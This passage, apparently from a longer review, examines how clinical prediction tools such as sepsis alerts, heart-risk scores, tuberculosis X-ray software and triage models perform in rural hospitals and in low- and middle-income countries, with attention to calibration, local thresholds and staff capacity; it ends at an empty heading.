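Two other studies in the review each tested existing tools at a single rural hospital. Brown and Davis say that both found differences between rural and urban populations, but neither study included urban patients. Each compared its results with those published by other researchers.

The older one concerns trauma patients who need a massive transfusion, meaning at least ten units of red blood cells within 24 hours. *Comparison of massive blood transfusion predictive models in the rural setting* (Krumrei, Park and colleagues, 2012) applied three scores to 373 patients admitted to a rural trauma centre in 2008 and 2009, 38 of whom needed a massive transfusion. The Assessment of Blood Consumption (ABC) score gives one point each for a fast heart rate, low blood pressure, a penetrating wound and an ultrasound scan that suggests internal bleeding,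 and it flags anyone with two or more points. The other two scores, TASH and McLaughlin, need blood tests and longer equations.

| Score | Caught, of 38 | Specificity | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 34 | 85% | 0.86 |
| McLaughlin | 6 | 98% | 0.56 |
| TASH | 1 | 99.7% | 0.51 |

The C-statistics probably don't measure how well the three scores rank patients, though they seem to show that two of them perform very poorly and that TASH does no better than chance. When a tool gives only a yes or no, its C-statistic is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. With the specificities reported in The Hospitalist's *ABC Transfusion Model*, those averages are 0.87, 0.57 and 0.51, almost exactly the published C-statistics. Krumrei and colleagues counted a patient as flagged by these scores only at a predicted probability of 80%. When one patient in ten has the outcome, few will reach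 that probability, however well a score ranks them.

Other data support the idea that the trouble with TASH in the rural centre may have been its threshold, which a hospital can change quickly. *A comparison of clinical prediction scores*, a study of 331 trauma patients, found that TASH ranked patients by risk better than the other scores tested, with C-statistics of 0.72 to 0.82 depending on the outcome, but still had poor sensitivity. *A comparison of clinical prediction scores for massive traumatic hemorrhage* reports C-statistics of only 0.66 to 0.76 for ABC.

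Distance did affect the data. All three scores were developed in urban or military settings and validated without patients transferred from other hospitals. In the rural centre, 49% of patients were transfers, who may have received fluids or blood before staff measured the blood pressure used in the score. Blood acidity was missing for 46% of patients, though less often for those who needed a massive transfusion. The data had these problems even though the hospital was a top-level trauma centre and Krumrei worked at the Mayo Clinic. She recommended the ABC score for both urban and rural centres.

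Sridhar, Whitaker and colleagues (2022) make a stronger claim for local models in *Predicting Length of Stay using machine learning for total joint replacements*, a Montana study of 158 people who had a hip, knee or shoulder replaced at an 83-bed community hospital in the second half of 2020. They compared the actual length of each stay with the forecast from a free national calculator, which surgeons had built from data on 1.4 million patients at 393 institutions, many of them large teaching hospitals. The calculator's root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.21 days, compared with 0.70 days for a random forest trained at the hospital.

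That comparison makes the local model look too good, because it was trained on 127 of the 158 patients. On the other 31, its error was even lower, at 0.61 days, but their stays varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.69 days. Forecasting the average stay for every one of them would have done almost as well.

The calculator's poor performance may also have little to do with the hospital being rural. In November 2018 the hospital had opened a clinic that coordinates patients' preparation for surgery, and such programmes shorten stays. The calculator predicted longer stays than patients had, as it would at a city hospital that had made the same change. Sridhar and colleagues mention this explanation, along with differences between Montana's patients and the national ones, but they cannot separate the two with their data.

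### Sepsis alerts in small hospitals

The best recent evidence suggests that the tools do not perform worse for rural patients, at least in ranking patients by risk. Epic, the company behind a widely used US electronic health record, sells a model that warns of sepsis. Its second version is trained on each health system's own patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran this version for over five months in 2024 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a large Massachusetts health system. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the warnings could not change the outcomes. Two of the hospitals were critical access hospitals, a US federal category of small, mostly rural hospitals.

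| Hospitals | Encounters | With sepsis | C-statistic | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 academic | 85,513 | 3,354 (3.9%) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 5 community | 101,766 | 2,376 (2.3%) | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 2 critical access | 11,215 | 102 (0.9%) | 0.89 | 0.12 |

Because there were only 102 cases, the C-statistic for the critical access hospitals could plausibly be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.92, but even 0.86 is close to the academic figure. Under two other definitions of sepsis, the small hospitals had slightly higher C-statistics than the large ones, based on 31 and 19 cases.

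The low figure of 0.12 in the last column, which seems to conflict with the other results, reflects how rare sepsis was in the critical access hospitals. The column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over every level of sensitivity. A tool that guesses at random gets a score equal to the share of patients who have the outcome. The model scored about 13 times that share in the critical access hospitals and about 6 times in the academic ones.

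Staff at the critical access hospitals would still see a higher share of false alarms. At one possible threshold, the tool caught 82.4% of encounters with sepsis across all nine hospitals and wrongly flagged 19.3% of the rest. If those rates held at every hospital, about one flag in 7 would be right at the academic hospitals and one in 27 at the critical access hospitals. The two critical access hospitals would have had about 2,200 flagged encounters, 84 of them with sepsis.

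The equal C-statistics may be misleading for two reasons. Most encounters in the study were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The model's C-statistic was 0.92 for these visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. A small hospital that admits few people and transfers the sickest may therefore get a high overall C-statistic from its easy cases, and Dutta and colleagues did not break down the admitted patients by type of hospital. The recorded sepsis rate also depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, so a patient who leaves for a larger hospital before that happens may count as not having had sepsis.

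These small hospitals were also fortunate to belong to a rich health system, use the same electronic record as its academic centres, and run a model trained on that system's patients. The result shows that a sepsis model can rank patients well at a small hospital under those conditions. It may not apply to an independent hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere.

An earlier study of Epic's model suggests the same. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022, before Epic released the second version. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more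 patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to detect in people who are already very ill, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases, which include many rural hospitals.

### Why results differ from one hospital to the next

Performance varies a good deal between hospitals, even without grouping them as rural or urban. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found C-statistics from 0.82 to 0.92. A readmission study in Tennessee found 0.63, 0.68 and 0.56 at its sites. A difference of a few hundredths between one rural hospital and one city hospital could therefore have nothing to do with location.

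Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, measured this spread for predictions of death in intensive care. They used data from 70,126 stays at 179 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They trained a model at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays and tested it at the others, always using 1,631 patients so that bigger hospitals had no advantage. The models used age, whether the patient had come in for planned surgery, and twelve measurements from the first day, such as blood pressure and urine output.

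The middle half of the C-statistics fell between 0.78 and 0.83, with a median drop of only 0.018 from the training hospital to the new one. Calibration was less consistent, with a median slope of 0.85 and a quarter of slopes below 0.73, so the models' estimates were often too extreme. Some of the models that performed worst at other hospitals came from the hospital with the most patients in the database. When Singh and colleagues tested models trained on its data elsewhere, the C-statistic fell by a median of 0.087 and the calibration slope by 0.31. Despite its many patients, that hospital was not typical, as its death rate was well below that of the others.

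Grouping the hospitals into four regions raised the median slope to 0.97. The regional models combined data from many hospitals, but they also trained on 5,000 patients each instead of 1,631, and the study does not separate the two effects. Grouping did not remove differences between racial groups in the share of deaths the models missed, which had a median of 9 percentage points between hospitals and 4 between regions.

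The researchers also found that a hospital's region, number of beds and teaching status explained some of the differences in its patient data, but a good part remained unexplained. They did not test rurality as a factor, and their main comparison left out small hospitals because it used only the ten busiest. A side result was that the amount by which two hospitals' data differed was only weakly related to how much performance a model lost when moved between them. So it is not safe to assume that a tool will fail at a rural hospital just because its patient data look different.

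Case mix has the best support of the proposed explanations, based on Lyons and colleagues' study of nine hospitals. With so few hospitals, it is hard to separate case mix from other factors, because the hospitals with the most sepsis are often also the largest, the most academic and the ones that treat the most cancer. Hospital size plays some part in the intensive care data. Neither study measured rurality, so neither provides evidence on whether it is a cause in its own right.

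### Too hopeful outside the cities

The largest comparison comes from Germany, where ambulance services use a score called RACA to estimate the chance that a person whose heart has stopped will regain a pulse during resuscitation. The score uses eight facts, including age, the heart's rhythm and whether anyone saw the collapse. In *Spatial heterogeneity in risk-adjusted return of spontaneous circulation*, Lee, Bender and colleagues (2026) refitted it to German registry data from 2014 to 2023, keeping a fifth of the 145,780 cases for testing.

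Overall, the refitted score was well calibrated, with an intercept of −0.016 and a slope of 0.97. But it predicted that too many patients outside cities would regain a pulse and, over part of the range, that too few would inside them. These errors largely cancelled out, so an analyst who checked only the national figures would have missed them. The score had also overpredicted recovery outside urban areas in earlier tests in Germany and elsewhere in Europe, which makes this one of the few rural findings that several groups have repeated.

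The error is fairly small. After Lee and colleagues added the type of area to the score, a patient with a 45% chance of regaining a pulse in a big city had about a 41% chance outside the cities if all eight facts were the same. This change removed the overprediction outside the cities but barely raised the C-statistic, from 0.735 to 0.737.

The cause of the 4-point gap is unknown. Bystanders attempted resuscitation more often outside the cities (42% of cases, against 36% in the largest ones), and the median ambulance took 9 minutes instead of 8, so these factors explain little of the gap. Lee and colleagues suspect differences in how dispatchers and local volunteers organise the response. Because the registry records many places only by county, the researchers had to group towns and suburbs with the countryside. If the problem is mainly rural, the gap for rural patients is probably larger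 than 4 points.

The correction clearly makes RACA better for estimating a patient's chances, but it may not make it better for judging services. Services use RACA to compare their actual results with expected ones, and the correction lowers the expected results for services outside the cities. If patients there do worse because there are too few ambulances and crews, the corrected score builds the effect of that shortage into the expected results.

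### Remote and Indigenous communities

The largest recorded error of this kind comes from remote Australia. The Framingham score, derived from a long-running study of residents of a Massachusetts town, estimates the risk of heart disease from age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. The *Better Indigenous Risk stratification for Cardiac Health study (BIRCH) protocol* describes work by Wang and colleagues in remote Aboriginal communities, where the score predicted 4.4 new cases of coronary heart disease per 1,000 people per year. The actual rate was 11.0, or 2.5 times as high. Among younger women, the actual rate was more than 30 times the predicted rate.

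The score would predict about 4 cases per 100 people over ten years, when about 10 would occur. If a clinic offered preventive drugs to people with a predicted risk of at least 10%, many of those who went on to develop heart disease would not be offered them. Wang's figures cover average risk, so they do not show how well the score ranked people.

Remoteness may not explain all of the error. *Validation study of GRACE risk scores in indigenous and non-indigenous patients* notes that about a third of Aboriginal people in Western Australia lived in Perth, the state capital, and 40% in remote or very remote areas. It also notes that Aboriginal people have coronary events at three times the rate of other Australians of the same age. Some of that excess comes from diabetes, smoking and high blood pressure, which the Framingham score takes into account, but the rest could well affect Aboriginal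 people in cities too. Isolating the effect of remoteness would require comparing remote and urban members of the same population, and Wang's study covered only remote communities.

A tool built for an Indigenous community can do much better. *Artificial intelligence and suicide prevention*, a systematic review, describes models by Haroz and colleagues that estimate who in a Native American community is at risk in the two years after a first suicide attempt. The review reports C-statistics of 0.81 to 0.87, depending on the method, compared with 0.57 for a history of attempts alone. That comparison is weak because, according to the review, everyone in the group had already made an attempt. But 0.81 is still respectable, and it shows that the records of a small Indigenous community can hold enough information for a useful model. It does not show whether the models would work in other communities.

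### How large is the gap?

The gap varies by measure and setting. It seems to be small or absent in how well the tools rank patients by risk. There was no such gap in the Massachusetts hospitals, and in Indiana it was statistically significant for only one of the two models. Differences are easier to find in the level of predicted risk and in results at a fixed threshold. These range from a few percentage points in Indiana and Germany to a factor of two and a half in remote Aboriginal communities, where the population differed from the original one in many ways besides its distance from a city.

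In Indiana, Germany and remote Australia, the tools underestimated risk for patients outside the cities. The Montana calculator erred in the other direction, overestimating how long patients would stay in hospital. Underestimation is roughly what one would expect if thin records and unmeasured hardship hide risk, but four cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and researchers are more likely to write about a subgroup when a tool performs poorly for it.

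A fairer test would compare rural and urban patients of the same age, race and severity of illness, and follow them to whichever hospital they ended up in. None of these studies did both, so an unknown part of each gap may be due to differences in patients' ages, local admission habits or transfers between hospitals.

The places with good enough data to make a comparison are also unusual. Indiana has a statewide exchange, Germany has a national registry, and the two critical access hospitals in Massachusetts are supported by an academic health system. Only four of the 14 predictive studies in Brown and Davis's review used data from an independent, non-academic medical centre. At a small hospital with no such partner, the tools may perform just as well or much worse, and the hospital has little means of finding out which.

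## What happens when tools are used in low- and middle-income countries?

When a tool moves from a rich country to a poorer one, the patients, diseases and available blood tests may all change, so its errors can be larger and harder to trace.

### From Oxford to Vietnam

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, tested UK-trained models in Vietnam. The models use a patient's first blood tests and vital signs to detect covid-19. The researchers trained them at Oxford University Hospitals on 701 patients who had tested positive in the first wave and a much larger group who had come to hospital before the pandemic. They then tested the models on 72,223 patients at four groups of UK hospitals, including Oxford during the second wave, and on 3,431 patients at two specialist infectious-disease hospitals, one in Ho Chi Minh City and one in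 Hanoi. Of the three types of model, a neural network did best in Vietnam, and the Vietnamese figures below are for that network.

The Vietnamese data came from an intensive-care registry and lacked 11 of the 25 inputs that earlier versions of the model had used, including counts of five types of white blood cell, several liver tests and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Some of these tests are not routine on admission at the two hospitals. The researchers therefore retrained the models on the 14 inputs that both countries had. The retrained models were less accurate even in the UK, where the C-statistic fell from 0.86–0.89 to 0.76–0.82.

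The drop was much larger in Vietnam. The C-statistic was 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi; guessing would give 0.5. The researchers had chosen a threshold meant to catch 85% of patients with covid-19. In Ho Chi Minh City it caught 91%, but it also flagged 86% of the patients without covid-19. About 76% of flagged patients there had the disease, compared with 75% of all patients, so a flag gave doctors almost no new information.

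Yang and colleagues estimated each Vietnamese patient's missing inputs by finding UK patients who were similar on the 14 shared inputs and combining their values. The C-statistics rose only to 0.590 and 0.522. These estimates add no new measurements of the Vietnamese patients.

Local data helped more. For each hospital, the researchers fine-tuned a trained network by continuing its training on the earliest 20% of that hospital's patients (364 people in Ho Chi Minh City and about 320 in Hanoi). They used the next 20% to set a new threshold. They also built models from scratch on the same patients. They tested each model on later patients at its own hospital and on all or most of the patients at the other one.

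| Model, using the 14 shared inputs | C-statistic in Ho Chi Minh City | C-statistic in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Oxford model, fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| Oxford model, fine-tuned in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Built in Ho Chi Minh City only | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Built in Hanoi only | 0.608 | 0.662 |

Adapting the models with data from a few hundred local patients therefore recovered a good part of the loss. How the adapted models rank against each other is less certain, because many of the figures have a margin of error of about ±0.05. Even the best of them ranked patients worse than the 14-input models did in the UK. The fine-tuned models' specificity was between 33% and 42%, so they still flagged most patients without covid-19.

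The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of simply moving a model to another country. The UK patients came through emergency departments with every kind of complaint, while the Vietnamese patients were in intensive care at hospitals that took the most serious infections. Yang and colleagues point out that covid-19 is much harder to tell from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg, so the same model might well have struggled in a British intensive care unit. Errors in the records may also have contributed. The lowest haemoglobin value in the Vietnamese data was 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life, but 11 grams per decilitre would be unremarkable. Someone may have entered the number in the wrong unit, and the researchers left it in because such mistakes would also occur when the tool was in use.

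### One model for both countries

Scarce local data can also be included in training from the start. Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, pooled the UK records with those of 1,820 patients from the Ho Chi Minh City hospital, who made up only 2.6% of the training data.

These appear to be the same 1,820 patients as in the first study, but the inputs differ. The pooled study had the white-cell counts and one of the liver tests that the registry lacked, but not the registry's bilirubin and urea results. Some of the "missing" inputs were therefore in the hospital's records. A clinic that seems unable to run a tool may need to link two databases more than it needs a new laboratory test.

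The researchers compared a neural network with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Across all the test patients, the C-statistic was 0.866 for the neural network and 0.876 for XGBoost, so a developer might have considered the two interchangeable. At the Vietnamese hospital, the C-statistics were 0.723 and 0.836. Vietnamese patients made up only about 1% of the test set, so this larger difference barely affected the overall C-statistics.

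XGBoost ranked the Vietnamese patients almost as well as those in the UK, where its C-statistic was between 0.859 and 0.909. But with one threshold for all five sites, it flagged 84% of the Vietnamese patients who did not have covid-19. The model may have learned to recognise patients from the Vietnamese hospital, three-quarters of whom had the disease, and raised all their scores together. A separate threshold for that hospital could prevent many of these false positives.

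Respiratory rate and temperature differed most between the two countries. The hospital in Ho Chi Minh City used non-digital thermometers under the arm, and its busy staff may not have counted breaths carefully unless a patient looked unwell. Removing temperature from the inputs raised the network's C-statistic there to 0.768, while removing respiratory rate lowered it to 0.694. A badly recorded measurement can still contain useful information, so developers have to test whether dropping it helps.

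The pooled model had an easier test than the fine-tuned ones. Its developers split the Vietnamese patients randomly between training and test sets, so it was trained and tested on patients treated in the same months. Its score of 0.836 is therefore not evidence that pooling works better than fine-tuning.

### Heart-risk scores can err in either direction

The usual check on an imported cardiovascular score is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of heart attacks or other events that occurred divided by the number the score predicted. A ratio of 1 is ideal. The ratio was 2.5 for the Framingham score in the remote Aboriginal communities described earlier.

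*Discrimination and calibration performances of non-laboratory-based and laboratory-based cardiovascular risk predictions*, a systematic review, reports that later Framingham equations instead overestimated risk in Australia, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. Both errors have now been found in Australia, which suggests that a country is too large a unit for deciding how to correct a score. Underestimation leaves some high-risk people without preventive drugs, while overestimation leads to needless treatment. If a clinic offers the drugs at a predicted risk of 10% and the ratio of observed to predicted risk is 0.5, someone whose score is 12% has a real risk of only 6% but is still offered them.

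The review is also relevant to clinics without a laboratory, because many scores have a version that omits blood tests, usually by replacing cholesterol with body mass index. The median C-statistic was 0.74 both with and without laboratory tests, and the two versions of a score typically differed by only 0.01. Leaving out blood tests therefore has little effect on how well a score ranks patients by risk. Both versions of the Framingham equations overestimated risk in the same three countries, so leaving out the tests doesn't correct miscalibration.

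Evidence from Africa is harder to use. *Comparison of framingham risk model, atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk model* tested two American scores, including Framingham, and the Scottish ASSIGN score on residents of Limpopo province in South Africa. The researchers compared the scores with the thickness of the carotid artery wall in the neck, since a thicker wall is a sign of early artery disease. The scores did poorly at separating people with thicker walls from people with thinner ones. The researchers suggested that their small sample and their low cut-off for a thick wall, 0.6 millimetres, may have contributed.

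Wall thickness also differs from the outcome these scores predict, a heart attack or stroke years later, so the Limpopo study cannot provide an observed-to-expected ratio or show whether the scores overestimate or underestimate risk there. That would require following residents for years and recording who fell ill and who died of what. Recalibrating a chart from national death statistics avoids some of that work, but the chart's accuracy then depends on the quality of those statistics.

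### Chest X-rays and the choice of threshold

Researchers have tested tuberculosis software in many more poor countries. More than ten million people develop tuberculosis each year, and health authorities never learn of over three million of them. A chest X-ray can pick out people who need a sputum test, but many clinics have nobody trained to read one. Computer-aided detection software scores how strongly the X-ray suggests tuberculosis, on a scale such as 0 to 100. Staff then ask anyone who scores above a threshold for a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for the bacteria.

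Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. WHO (2021) made the recommendation conditional and rated the evidence as low-certainty, and WHO (2025) kept it. The original decision rested on evaluations of three products. WHO approved six in June 2025, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a copy of the announcement published by the patient organisation EATG. WHO does not yet recommend the software for children under 15, and anyone who screens positive should have a confirmatory test before treatment.

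WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes a score that staff compare with a threshold they choose themselves. A WHO toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, helps programmes choose a threshold for the people they screen.

The threshold has to be chosen locally because its sensitivity and specificity can differ between populations. People with both HIV and tuberculosis tend to have lower scores because their disease often involves few bacteria and little visible lung damage. More of them fall below the threshold, which lowers sensitivity. People who recovered from tuberculosis years ago may still have scars that raise their scores, which can lower specificity. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* found that most products performed worse in people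 with past tuberculosis, and that the X-ray machine affected the performance of some products.

Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, compared seven products on the same 3,901 adults. These adults had gone to outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda or Vietnam with a cough lasting at least two weeks. The minimum target for this use is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. With thresholds set to give 90% sensitivity overall, specificity ranged from 30.9% for the weakest product to 73.5% for the strongest, CAD4TB. Two others, qXR and INSIGHT CXR, also reached 70%.

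Those figures are averages across the seven countries. In an earlier analysis of this study, which covered five products, CAD4TB with a single threshold caught only 80% of tuberculosis cases in Tanzania but more than 90% in Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar. Tanzanian patients with tuberculosis tended to have fewer bacteria in their sputum, which may explain why the software missed more of them. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each country or group so that sensitivity was 90% in all of them.

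| CAD4TB with its own threshold for each group | Specificity at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Men | 73.0% |
| Women | 63.8% |
| People with past tuberculosis | 58.2% |
| Patients in Tanzania | 47.6% |
| People with HIV | 46.0% |

A new threshold can restore sensitivity, but it also produces more false alarms. To catch 90% of tuberculosis cases among people with HIV, a clinic using CAD4TB would have to send more than half of those without tuberculosis for a sputum test. Worodria and colleagues found that local thresholds generally reduced the differences between groups, except for people with HIV, people with past tuberculosis and people aged 50 or over. In these groups, the scores of people with and without tuberculosis overlap too much for a threshold to separate them well. Human readers have similar trouble with the same X-rays, so a clinic without a reader may still benefit from the software.

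People with HIV or previous tuberculosis can make up a large share of a clinic's patients. *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025) tested another product on X-rays from 1,890 people, of whom 37.2% had HIV and 23.8% had had tuberculosis before. *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) reports that one possible remedy, adding a cheap blood test for C-reactive protein, did not help.

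### What a lower threshold costs

Screening people who have not sought care raises a different problem, because most of them never have a sputum test. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025), Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues screened 52,835 people aged 15 or over in rural and semi-urban areas around Kampala, Uganda, whether or not they had symptoms. The researchers used portable X-ray machines and qXR software, whose manufacturer recommends a threshold of 0.5. For most of the study, they asked everyone who scored 0.1 or more for a sputum sample.

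| qXR score | People with a valid sputum result | Tuberculosis found | Tests per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.49 | 4,587 | 55 | 83 |
| 0.5 and above | 2,630 | 327 | 8 |

A programme with few test cartridges has good reason to keep the threshold at 0.5, although it will miss cases. How many it misses depends on how common tuberculosis was among the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1, none of whom the researchers asked for sputum. If 0.1% of them had tuberculosis, sensitivity would be 79% at a threshold of 0.5 and 90% at 0.1. If 0.3% had it, which is the estimated national prevalence, sensitivity would be 66% and 75%. Sung and colleagues preferred the lower share, citing another Ugandan study that had tested everyone. The uncertainty is still larger than most of the differences between products. As with the hidden diabetes cases discussed earlier, it arises because some people were never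 tested.

The study also illustrates how much accuracy depends on who is screened. At a sensitivity of about 90%, qXR had an estimated specificity of 84% in this population. A newer version had a specificity of about 68% among people with a persistent cough at the Ugandan clinic in the seven-country study. Many passers-by have clear lungs and are easy to rule out, while people with a persistent cough often have some other lung disease.

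Sung and colleagues then asked whether different thresholds for men and women, and for people above and below 40, would find more cases with the same number of unnecessary tests. Tuberculosis was about as common in both age groups, but 26% of the older people scored at least 0.1, compared with 9% of the younger people. They set each group's threshold at the score where about 2% of people would test positive. The thresholds were 0.47 for younger men, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for younger women and 0.89 for older women.

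Sensitivity rose only slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, at the same specificity. The difference was barely statistically significant, and several alternative analyses found similar gains that chance could explain. The separate thresholds also change who goes untested. A 45-year-old man with a score of 0.7 would give sputum, while a woman of the same age and score would not, even if she had tuberculosis.

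In practice, the number of tests a programme can handle may determine which threshold it uses. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a Médecins Sans Frontières project in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Staff began with a CAD4TB threshold of 25, which matched the radiologists' previous rate of referring 35% of people for sputum tests. Within two weeks referrals reached 37.5%, so staff raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it again, to 32, and referrals fell from 32.6% to below 25%. The share of screened people found to have tuberculosis also fell, from 4.9% to 4.2%.

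If the people screened before and after the last change were alike, the higher threshold spared at least 76 people in every 1,000 a sputum test and missed about 7 more cases of tuberculosis. This estimate is uncertain because the two groups may have differed and staff did not test people below the threshold. Overall, the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases. Matching the software's referral rate to the radiologists' needs no statistician, and any clinic that counts its referrals could do it. But it does not ensure that the software refers the same people as the radiologists, or the people who need testing.

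### Does building the tool locally solve the problem?

Some teams design a tool around the clinics that will use it. Researchers in Uganda, Kenya and Canada developed Smart Triage to sort children arriving at under-resourced hospitals by how urgently they need care. Because a tool made for one African hospital may not suit the next, its developers have tested it more widely. Kigo, Kamau and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, tested it on patients whose data were not used to build it. Zhang, Wiens and colleagues (2024), in *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group*, tested it in new places and analysed age groups separately. Normal heart and breathing rates change quickly in early childhood, so a formula that suits toddlers may not work for newborns. Kamau, Kigo and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between the Smart Triage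 model and the Emergency Triage Assessment*, compared the tool with the standard triage guidelines at two public hospitals in Kenya. This comparison is more useful to a nurse than any C-statistic because the tool would replace those guidelines.

Smart Triage's effect on care is hard to isolate because, in both of the following studies, it was introduced together with a quality-improvement programme. Ansermino, Pillay and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program for children*, studied facilities in Kenya and Uganda using an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in care before a change with the trend afterwards. Goertzen, Pillay and colleagues (2025), in *Improving pediatric care in Uganda with a digital platform*, reviewed past records from Uganda. Closer attention to delays could speed up treatment even if the model's risk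 estimates were useless, so neither study can show that the model alone caused an improvement. A trial could separate the two effects if some hospitals ran the programme with the model and others ran it without.

A tool with few inputs is easier to use in new clinics, but some clinics may be unable to collect even those. *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model* describes a South African tool that predicts which emergency patients with suspected covid-19 will do badly. The tool uses basic facts about the patient and vital signs, which its developers expect other middle-income countries to have. It also needs a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, and the developers warn that this may limit its use in poorer settings.

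Direct evidence that training on local data improves a model is mixed. In *Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning*, a model trained on Vietnamese X-rays scored 0.668 on F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. An earlier model trained on foreign X-rays had scored 0.653 on Vietnamese images. The scores come from separate studies, so the difference of 0.015 could easily be due to the choice of test images.

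Where a company is based is also a poor guide to where its product will work well. DrAid, a product in the seven-country tuberculosis study, comes from a Hanoi company. In the earlier analysis, at a common threshold, it was less specific in Vietnam than it was overall, and more specific in India. Its scores may run higher in Vietnam, which a local threshold could correct, but a Vietnamese clinic would still have needed to set that threshold even though the product is Vietnamese.

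The covid-19 study provides the clearest evidence because it tested two local models in each other's city. In Hanoi, the model built in Ho Chi Minh City had a C-statistic of 0.639, close to the 0.662 of Hanoi's own model and far above the imported model's 0.515. In Ho Chi Minh City, most of the advantage over the imported model disappeared. Hanoi's model reached only 0.608, compared with 0.577 for the imported model and 0.664 for the local one. Building a model in the same country therefore helped, but some performance was still lost when the model was used in another city. Both sites were also specialist hospitals with similar patients. A district clinic that sees mostly ordinary fevers and injuries would differ from either hospital far more than the two differ from each other.

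No such clinic took part in the Vietnamese studies, and much of the tuberculosis research took place in or near large cities such as Manila, Lusaka and Kampala. None of the tuberculosis or covid-19 evaluations came from Latin America, West Africa, Central Asia or the Pacific islands. No study described here tested a readmission or diabetes tool in a low- or middle-income country. The Ugandan screening study gave pregnant women a sputum test instead of an X-ray, so its accuracy figures do not cover them. The tuberculosis figures from Uganda, Zambia and the seven-country comparison exclude younger children.

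## Can an accurate tool still widen the gap?

A correct warning helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. Two clinics can therefore get very different results from a tool that is equally accurate in both, and the one with more staff will usually gain more.

### Sixty visits for 260 flags

In the example from the first section, the tool flags 260 of 1,000 patients, and 80 of those 260 are ill. A clinic with enough staff to see all 260 finds all 80. A clinic that has time for only 60 visits and chooses among the flagged patients at random finds about 18 (60 × 80/260).

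Picking at random wastes the risk estimates the tool has already made for every patient. Suppose the tool flags everyone with a risk of 20% or more, its estimates are accurate, and the flagged patients divide as follows.

| Predicted risk | Flagged patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 20 | 13 |
| 35% to 49% | 40 | 17 |
| 20% to 34% | 200 | 50 |

Staff who start with the highest-risk people will use their 60 visits on the first two rows and find 30 ill people, 12 more than they would find in 60 random visits. The clinic can't reach the other 50 ill people until it has more staff.

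A clinic can set a threshold from its capacity by listing its patients from a recent month, sorting them from highest to lowest predicted risk and counting down to the number that staff can see. The risk of the last patient counted becomes the threshold, which here is 35%. The method needs no outcome data, so even a small clinic can use it. Staff have to repeat the count when the mix of patients changes, as the Manila tuberculosis project did when its referrals rose. If patients can safely wait a few days, a ranked list works better than a fixed threshold, because staff still see the highest-risk patients first in a busy week.

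Ranking patients helps more when the tool ranks them accurately. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two readmission models, one that used laboratory results (C-statistic 0.854) and one that did not (0.728). Staff saw roughly the same number of patients with either model, but the model with laboratory results identified many more of the readmissions and produced larger expected savings. The savings depend on an assumed rate at which contacts prevent readmissions. Still, a hospital that cannot get laboratory results in time would probably get less from the same staff hours.

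Whether the tool has widened the gap between two clinics depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose each clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and one clinic has time to see 260 of its patients and the other 60. If both choose patients at random, without the tool, they find 26 and 6 ill people. With the tool and a ranked list, they find 80 and 30. The difference grows from 20 people to 50, while the ratio falls from more than four to one to less than three to one. Patients at both clinics are better off. If the smaller clinic instead sees its flagged patients in no particular order, it finds 18 ill people, and the ratio doesn't improve.

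Scarcity also makes errors in the predicted risks more harmful. Suppose a patient who lives far from the clinic has a true risk of 50%, but the tool predicts 25%. The larger clinic sees everyone above 20%, so the error makes no difference there. The smaller clinic sees only patients above 35%, so the error keeps this patient from being seen.

### What a false alarm costs

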